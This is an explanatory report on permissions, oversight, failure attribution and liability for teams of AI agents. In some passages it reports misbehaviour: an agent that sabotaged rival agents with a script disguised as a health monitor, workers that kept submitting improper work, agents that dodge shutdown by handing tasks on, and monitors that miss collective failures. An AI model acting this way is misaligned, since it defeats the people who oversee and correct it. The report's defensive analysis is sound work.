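Software has to tell agents apart before it can apply different permissions to them. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, linked to a named person responsible for it. If all the buyer's agents log in with the buyer's password, the mail server can't refuse the debt worker without also refusing the buyer, and its records show only that "the buyer" sent a message. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It recommends that agents instead present a credential naming both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it.

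The next step is to decide what each agent needs. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets the permissions its task requires and no others. Suppose the buyer adds a reviewer and a mail agent to the orchestrator and its four workers. The permissions might be:

| | Read the accounts | Write to the draft | Send email | Approve the final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Yes | Any chapter | No | No |
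| Each of the four workers | Yes | Its own chapter | No | No |
| Reviewer | Yes | Comments only | No | Can reject but not approve |
| Mail agent | No | No | Only messages the buyer has approved | No |
| Buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the debt worker could open only the loan agreements, it couldn't find the note about leasing income that the revenue worker misread. Anthropic's teams give agents broad read access. They set a few boundaries around whole workspaces and document libraries, and share everything inside a boundary with all its people and agents. An agent can't use a decision it can't find, and sharing documents one by one leaves people and agents unsure who may see what.

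It therefore makes sense to give agents more freedom to read than to act, provided that those with access to confidential material can't send it elsewhere. Telling them to be discreet isn't enough. Reid and colleagues cite a study of meeting summaries in which models leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit privacy instructions. In the table, no agent can both read the accounts and send email. A worker could still include the figures in a message it drafts for the mail agent, which is one reason for the buyer to read each message.

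Permissions to act should be narrow because agents may use whatever permissions they have. In one experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages, and they began to sabotage each other. *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了* (一水, 2026), a Chinese news report on the experiment, describes how an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script that repeatedly found and stopped its rivals' programs. The agent gave the script random names and disguised it as a "system health monitor". An agent with permission to stop only its own programs couldn't have done this, although its orders would still have conflicted with the others'.

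Access should also end when the agent no longer needs it. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a credential belongs to one agent, lists that agent's permissions and is valid between two set times, though the owner can cancel it early. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo, but would grant access to sensitive systems only during a task.

Cancelling a permission has no effect if the software checks it only at the start. If the revenue worker passes its only check at nine and the buyer withdraws its access at noon, it can keep reading all afternoon. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that permission changes interrupt agents mid-task.

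### Passing permissions down a chain

When one agent appoints another, the new agent should never hold more than the agent that appointed it. If ⊆ means "is contained in", the rule is

worker's permissions ⊆ orchestrator's permissions ⊆ buyer's permissions

The set of permissions can shrink at each step but can't grow, so the last agent in a chain of ten has no permission that the buyer lacked. A worker's access should also end no later than the orchestrator's.

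In the table, the orchestrator can write to any chapter, so it can let each worker write to one. It can't appoint the mail agent, because it has no right to send email. It also can't appoint the reviewer, which can reject a report the orchestrator has assembled. The buyer has to appoint both.

South and colleagues describe how a service could check such a grant. Their design uses three tokens, which here means digital documents that a computer can verify:

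1. The buyer logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token that identifies the buyer.
2. The agent receives a token of its own, which can include its abilities and limitations.
3. The buyer signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

The service checks the signature, both identities and the limits before it gives the agent access. Changing a limit would invalidate the signature.

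An agent can have permission to do something without being allowed to pass that permission on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate "meta-permissions" for this, since an agent may be good at a task but a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. The buyer could let the orchestrator grant access to the accounts but not let the workers appoint helpers.

Narrowing permissions at every step can block necessary work, because each agent has to predict what the next one will need. If each handoff has a 10% chance of leaving out a necessary permission, the last of three agents has everything it needs only 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues had this problem when they let agents tighten rules but never relax them, and the system blocked many calls that the tasks required. Agents therefore need a way to ask for missing permissions, although waiting for an answer takes time.

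### The confused deputy

A chain of delegation can go wrong even when every agent has the right permissions. Suppose the debt worker is checking whether the kitchen equipment maker pays its suppliers on time. It isn't allowed to send email, so it writes to the mail agent, "Please ask the steel supplier about overdue invoices." If the mail server only checks whether the mail agent may send email, the message goes out. The debt worker has got around its email ban, and the supplier now knows that someone is investigating its customer.

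Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In Hardy's example, a program had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the program to save its output to the billing file, and the program overwrote it. Tomašev and colleagues worry mainly about outsiders who trick an agent, but the debt worker in the earlier example is only trying to help. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to the mistake, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

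The remedy is to tie each request to its original authority. The debt worker's request then carries a signed record of who appointed whom and what each was allowed to do, and the mail agent passes this record on to the server. The server allows only what both agents have a right to:

allowed action = what the mail agent may do ∩ what the debt worker may ask for

The symbol ∩ means "what the two have in common". The buyer hasn't given the debt worker the right to request any email, so the server refuses. If the buyer decides the question is worth asking, the buyer can approve one message to one supplier, and the same check will let it through.

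Reid and colleagues recommend repeating this check at every sensitive action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a second attempt. They also describe a variant in which an agent starts a new agent with a permission the first one lacks. The rule that permissions can't grow prevents this. Neither measure stops a bad request from an agent that is allowed to make it. If the buyer approves a message that contains a confidential figure, the message will pass every check.

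These recommended controls are based on long experience with ordinary software. There is no comparable body of experiments on how often agents in teams become confused deputies, or on how much signed requests reduce the problem.

### What existing protocols offer

Much of the technology needed already exists. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give a calendar service access to their flight bookings without sharing their airline password. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards can already link an agent to the person responsible for it, and failures to do so come from gaps in how organisations use them.

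Companies have moved quickest on payments, where *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three systems. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's consent as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, so an agent can't use approval for a $30 database search to buy a $3,000 subscription. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, standardises how agents check out. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop confirm which agent it is dealing with.

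*Provable Authority* proposes a design for spending limits that several agents share. Suppose the buyer allows $1,000 for data. Two workers check the balance at the same moment, each sees $1,000, and each buys a report for $800. Together, the purchases exceed the limit by $600. In the proposed design, the software checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step, then issues a credential that works only once. The second worker would find $200 left, and the software would refuse its purchase.

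### Separating writing from approval

Banks have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to release it. Teams of agents can separate duties the same way by not letting the agent that writes a change approve it. Anthropic's company teams often pair a "doer" with a "verifier". The software has to enforce the separation by comparing the writer's identity with the approver's. It also has to prevent a writer from appointing its own approver, which is why the buyer appoints the reviewer in the finance example.

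A second agent helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 changes are bad and a reviewer misses a tenth of the bad ones, so two get through. If half the bad changes instead come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it approves all ten of those and misses one of the other ten, so 11 get through. Separation of duties still keeps an agent from approving its own work to finish sooner.

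Review may not change how the workers behave, either. In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewing agent rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 workers still submitted one. The team then depends on the reviewer to keep catching bad work.

### Limits on money, time and numbers

Limits on individual agents don't cap what the team can do. Suppose each agent may spend $20 and start three others. After five rounds, a single agent has grown to a team of 364, which can spend $7,280 without breaking a rule. Reid and colleagues recommend limits for the whole platform on how many agents run at once, how much of its resources they use and how often they call other services.

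If the orchestrator crashes or the buyer stops it, its workers may keep running with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down the chain, so that stopping the orchestrator stops every agent below it. As a backup, each agent should have a maximum lifetime, such as two hours, to limit how much time it can waste if the shutdown message gets lost.

These measures are recommended but haven't been tested experimentally, though they don't depend on how a model behaves. For example, a program with a two-hour limit closes whether or not the agent has finished. This may interrupt good work, so agents should save their progress before the limit.

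### Actions that need a person

Tomašev and colleagues suggest deciding how much control an action needs partly by whether anyone can undo it. Drafting an email is reversible, while sending one, making a trade or deleting a database generally isn't. In the finance example, agents could read, calculate and edit the draft freely, but would need the buyer's approval to contact a supplier, spend more than $100 or release the report. South and colleagues add a useful default of having the software check with a person when the rules neither allow nor forbid an action.

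Each request for approval delays the work. In the earlier example, ten agents finished the report in 1 hour and 54 minutes. If they had to stop for six approvals in a row, and the buyer took 20 minutes to answer each, the approvals alone would add two hours.

Requests from all the agents also take up the same person's attention. If ten agents each need approval four times an hour and the buyer spends 90 seconds on each request, answering them takes the entire hour. People then tend to start clicking "approve" without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Reid and colleagues describe a further stage in which reviewers stop following the work and gradually lose the ability to judge it, at which point the approval step still takes time but protects nobody.

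Large organisations can run into this quickly. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September, according to Neely (2026), *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*. If each reviewer worked six hours a day and spent five minutes on each change, reviewing them all would have taken about 35 people in May and over 400 in September. Neely, who summarises a post by Anthropic's engineers, calls the company an extreme case but expects approval queues elsewhere to fail for the same reason.

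The obvious response is to ask people fewer, more important questions. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the system would slow down, pause less urgent agents or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Some of Anthropic's teams limit how much work agents do in a day, and some have an agent collect questions so a person can answer them together.

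Anthropic's teams review all of an agent's work at first, then widen its permissions for one type of task at a time after repeated successes. One team eventually gave its agents 500 bug fixes to handle on their own. But an agent that completes 50 independent tasks without a failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 6%. After 500 such tasks, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Success on easy tasks is also weak evidence of reliability on hard ones, and Anthropic advises testing again when the model changes.

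### When every agent stays within its permissions

Some failures happen even when every agent stays within its permissions. When agents flooded the job queue, for example, each request was permitted. This tragedy of the commons is one of five collective failures that Anthropic examined in December 2026. The others are rule proliferation, coordination failures, information cascades and free riding, in which members of a group leave the work to others.

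The researchers, Andrew Hall, Helen Wang and colleagues, recreated failures of this kind in controlled tests, then tried remedies that political economists have studied in human groups, such as different rules, procedures and incentives. They are optimistic that these remedies can help with some of the problems, at least in the short run, and describe the results as an early hint of which ones carry over to agents. Adding another approval step after each incident is particularly likely to produce too many rules, and every new rule also slows the agents that were behaving well.

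*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a more formal system, in which software monitors the agents as they run and applies rewards and penalties, and some agents enforce the rules. This is meant to make cooperation the better choice for each agent and to rely less on what it learned in training. The proposal is theoretical, and penalties may not influence agents as reliably as it assumes, given Vaid's finding that a third of agents kept submitting work that a reviewer nearly always rejected.

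A simpler remedy for the job queue is to limit each agent to one request a second. But an agent and 29 helpers it starts could still send 30 requests a second between them, so the limit has to apply to the combined requests of all the agents with the same owner. The queue can enforce that only if each agent's identity shows who owns it.

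## Who is answerable for what a team of agents does?

The buyer could approve every agent on the team without approving what the team does. Suppose outsiders must not learn which company is for sale, and each of the four worker agents may buy market data from the same supplier as long as it doesn't name the company. One asks about makers of commercial ovens, another about firms in a certain region, a third about firms with debts near $40 million, and a fourth about firms whose financial year ends in June. Together, these requests could let the supplier identify the company.

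If the supplier has 10,000 companies on file and each description independently fits one in ten, each question alone leaves 1,000 candidates. All four together leave 10,000 × 0.1⁴, or one. The supplier now knows the company's name, even though every worker kept to the rule.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Some properties of individual agents carry over to the team. If no agent can send email, neither can the team. But a spending limit on each agent doesn't keep the team's total under that limit, and four questions that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret.

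In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues argue that this is a general problem for AI safety because most safety work examines one system at a time. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network, and a group may have dangerous capabilities or goals that none of its members has. Even if each agent is faithful to its own user, the agents can still conflict when their users want different things.

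Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, extends the argument to oversight. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time would flag none of the four data requests. A group can also fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. For example, each agent might shut down when told to, but only after handing its unfinished task to another agent. Anderson also cites recent security incidents involving groups of agents, though some of those agents may have been misbehaving before they influenced one another.

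Simulations support part of this argument. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that seller agents could keep prices high without explicit agreement. Warning them against it was often not enough while the rules of the simulated market still rewarded it. The finding that teams did worst with moderately ambiguous instructions is more relevant to the buyer's agents, since they don't compete with each other. Agents followed clear assignments and adapted to very vague ones, but with partial instructions their attempts to adapt clashed with their fixed roles.

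Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the assembled team in a closed environment, with deliberate faults such as a missing worker or a late answer. The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of agents. If each of five agents can work properly, answer late or answer wrongly, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Running each combination 20 times, to allow for chance, takes 4,860 runs. Ten agents would take nearly 1.2 million runs, so the buyer can test only a sample.

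### What a log has to contain

Since testing can't catch everything, people also need to be able to work out afterwards what went wrong. In the leasing error, a worker misread $12,000 as $12 million and three chapters repeated the figure. A log of finished outputs would show the wrong number in all three chapters. It wouldn't show whether the cash-flow worker misread the accounts itself or received the number in its instructions. To settle that, the log needs:

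- every message, with the full context of the agent that received it
- the version of the model, instructions and documents each agent used
- the page and line behind each figure, and whatever each tool returned
- every approval, with the name of the person who gave it and what that person saw at the time.

Each entry also needs to identify the running copy that made it, so the buyer can tell the four workers apart. Reid and colleagues suggest also recording how the receiving agent interpreted a message, since a correct message can still lead to a wrong action.

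### Finding the agent and the step

Even with a good log, someone has to find the mistake in it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams and looked for the earliest mistake in each that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. At best, the language models identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

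Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on failures from the same collection.

| Logs | Average length | Right agent, best model | Right step, best model | Right step, random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 steps | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | About 11% |
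| Long | 29 steps | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | About 3% |

The scores on long logs are consistent with a test set of 28 failures, where each correct answer adds 3.6 points, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better. But even the best model picked the wrong step in most of the long logs.

Some small models held more information about the failure than their answers showed. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B directly, it found the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. The classifier has to learn from failures that people have already labelled, and few companies have such a collection.

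Better records also make it easier to find which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tested this on 220 failures with complete logs, which included what each agent had received. Its main method identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time, compared with 54% and 17% when the log held only outputs. Rerunning the team from the suspected step raised accuracy on the step to 33%. In these tests, the model diagnosing the failure was given the correct answer to the team's task. Without that answer, accuracy with complete logs fell to 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. A buyer who only suspects that the report is wrong doesn't have the correct answer either.

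The paper also estimates that at least 21% of the 184 earlier failures could not be reliably traced from outputs alone, so some of the low scores from 2025 reflect poor logs rather than poor diagnosis. Teams seem harder to diagnose than single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent logs out of one of its tests because methods already scored close to the maximum on them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was markedly worse at identifying which step caused a failure than which agent did.

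Which agent is responsible also depends on how the researchers define responsibility. Zhang and colleagues' definition assigns the leasing error to the revenue worker, because it made the first decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns a failure to a later agent if that agent was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the orchestrator was supposed to check the units, the leasing error would count against the orchestrator under this second definition, and the buyer would have reason to fix both the worker and the orchestrator.

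### Shared blame

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why tracing a harm to its source can fail. The log may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find, or there may be no decisive step because many reasonable actions together caused the harm. Better records can help with the first two problems.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose replacing the search for one culprit with degrees of responsibility. Suppose two workers make separate mistakes, each large enough on its own to make the buyer overpay. Correcting either one changes nothing, so a test that corrects one mistake at a time blames nobody. Their method builds on an existing measure:

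degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before correcting this mistake could prevent the harm. When two workers each make a mistake that is sufficient to cause the harm, *k* is 1 and each worker's degree is 1/2. In the leasing error, the harm would have been avoided if either the worker had read the note correctly or the orchestrator had checked it, so *k* is 0 and both have a degree of 1. These degrees add up to 2 because they aren't shares of a total, so an insurer couldn't use them to divide a bill.

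Their system also separates the questions of whether an agent had a duty, whether it broke that duty, whether the breach made a difference and what harm followed. This separation helps with the four data requests. Removing any one of them would have left the supplier with ten candidates, so each request was a cause of the leak. But no worker broke a rule, so the fault lies with the rule and therefore with whoever wrote it.

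The log in this design records signed messages, each listing the earlier messages its sender acted on. In tests on teams solving school mathematics problems, the design's error in assigning responsibility was about a third of a language-model judge's. The design works only if all influence between agents passes through the log, so it would miss one worker's edit to a shared spreadsheet outside the system. It also requires rerunning the team exactly, and with commercial models that run on someone else's computers, a rerun gives only statistical evidence.

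### One organisation, several, or none in charge

A perfect log is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their August 2026 framework for the Australian government around this problem. They distinguish three settings by the rules all the agents share.

| Setting | Who can act | Controls that remain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Complete logs, tests of the whole team, power to stop any agent | Methods for testing whole teams are immature, and companies rarely share data on failures |
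| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and the group or a platform for the shared rules | Joint tests, compatible signed logs, agreed definitions, cooling-off periods | No member can inspect the others' agents, and suppliers may use incompatible standards |
| Open environment | Each organisation, for its own agents only | Narrow tasks, distrust of unknown agents, voluntary identity standards | Nobody can issue identities to every agent or stop a failure that spreads across platforms |

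The buyer's own team is in the first setting. Its agents are in the second when they negotiate with the seller's and the bank's agents under a contract, and in the third when they question unknown agents on the web. A team can also change setting without its owner noticing. For example, a supplier that used to answer emails by hand may start using an agent, which the buyer's tests will not have covered.

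Mistakes are harder to undo in the second setting. The buyer can delete a wrong figure from a draft, but if an agent has accepted the bank's loan offer, the buyer needs the bank's cooperation to cancel the loan. The framework therefore suggests a cooling-off period before such deals take effect.

False consensus, for example, becomes harder for the buyer to control from one setting to the next. Reid and colleagues trace it to shared models and to conformity. Inside one organisation, the buyer can deal with both by choosing the models and sources, collecting each agent's first answer separately and assigning one agent to argue against the majority.

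Suppose the buyer's, seller's and bank's agents all value the company at $80 million. The three organisations may have bought the same model without knowing it. The buyer can't change the bank's model, or find out which one it is unless the contract requires the bank to disclose it. A clause requiring each side to submit its valuation and sources before seeing the others' would make the agents less likely to adjust their valuations to match, but only if all three organisations sign it.

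In an open environment, the buyer may not know how many parties are agreeing, because twenty agents that recommend a supplier could all belong to that supplier. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. The number of recommendations is weak evidence there. The buyer's remaining option is to treat the recommendations as unconfirmed and check the supplier's records directly.

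The framework is based on analysis rather than experiment, and its controls for open environments are the most speculative part. Many of these controls need public infrastructure that doesn't exist yet, such as a trusted body that issues identities to agents. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the failures they describe in open environments have not yet occurred on a large scale.

### Binding law

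The European Union's 2024 AI Act is binding. It sets different duties for providers, who develop a system or have one developed and put it into use under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their work. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must record events so that people can trace what happened. Du and Chen describe this duty as in force in August 2026. That was its original starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing it. The buyer's report on a company probably falls outside the high-risk list.

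The Act defines its duties in terms of an "AI system" and has no separate rules for several agents acting together. A company that connects agents from three suppliers to sort job applications therefore has to work out whether it is using three systems or one, and whether it has become the provider of the combination.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can seek the full amount from any of them, and so has less need to establish how much each supplier contributed. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost data, but not the money a buyer loses by paying too much for a company.

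Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that someone else was at fault. A company whose agents are involved can therefore try to blame the other companies involved, but not the agents themselves.

### Bills and voluntary guidance

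The AI LEAD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. Deployers would be liable in some cases, for example if they had substantially modified the system. Like the California law, the bill doesn't deal separately with teams of agents.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, is voluntary. Reid and colleagues list it as guidance on single agents, along with *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes intelligence partners. But they also cite the Singapore framework for two controls that matter to teams: tagging data with its origin as it passes between agents, and mapping what data moves between organisations.

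In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its aims include security and the ability of agents to work together. Such standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires them. The private standard AIUC-1 requires a record of everything the agents did, but only from companies that want its certificate.

### Developer, deploying organisation or user?

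Suppose a consulting firm runs the team of agents and sells the finished report to the buyer. The firm is the deploying organisation, the buyer is the user, and another company developed the model. If the report is wrong and the buyer overpays, all three can argue that someone else should bear the loss.

The consulting firm can be held answerable because it chose the agents, connected them and decided what each could do. It is also the only one of the three that can see the whole team at work. Reid and colleagues compare it to a manager, who answers for the staff. If the firm has named a person responsible for each agent, that person remains accountable even when nobody can later identify a single step that caused the failure. The firm could reply that it can't inspect the model's training and couldn't have predicted a flaw in it.

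That reply shifts attention to the developer. A flaw in a model affects every copy, and only the developer can remove it at the source. Training can also affect how agents treat each other. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason some of them deferred to other agents. The developer's defence is that it doesn't know how thousands of customers will connect their agents. A team may also use models from several developers, none of which has tested its model with the others' models.

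The user set the goal, benefits from the result and may know facts that nobody else does. If the buyer was told that the leasing figure was unconfirmed and used it anyway, it seems fair for the buyer to bear the loss. But the buyer paid the firm partly because it couldn't check the accounts itself. A person who approves dozens of requests an hour also isn't really judging them. A private customer is even less able to check than a company with its own accountants.

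In 1970, the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a flaw in the model makes agents misread units at 10,000 firms. The developer can fix it for $1 million, or each firm can add its own check for $300, or $3 million in total, so under this rule the developer should be liable. But if one firm forgot to connect its reviewer to the accounts, that firm should be liable, because it can correct the mistake for a few hundred dollars, while the developer would have to inspect 10,000 different teams to find it.

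This rule is harder to apply when nobody knows in advance who could have prevented the harm. The EU directive makes all the companies jointly liable, so the victim doesn't have to find out. Critics object that the victim will sue the richest company, which may have contributed least. That company can try to recover money from the others, but it needs the log to do so.

Blaming the agents would not compensate anyone, since they have no money. Reid and colleagues add that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent the way they would deter an employee. They leave open what the law should do about an agent that keeps running when it no longer has an accountable owner.

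The buyer and the firm can settle much of this in their contract. The firm could accept responsibility for how it connects and checks the agents, including errors such as the misread units. It could also agree to keep the full log for several years. The buyer would accept responsibility for decisions made against a written warning. The contract should also cover harm that occurs when every agent has followed its instructions, as with the four data requests. In that case, the firm was best placed to prevent the leak because it wrote the rule and could see all four requests.
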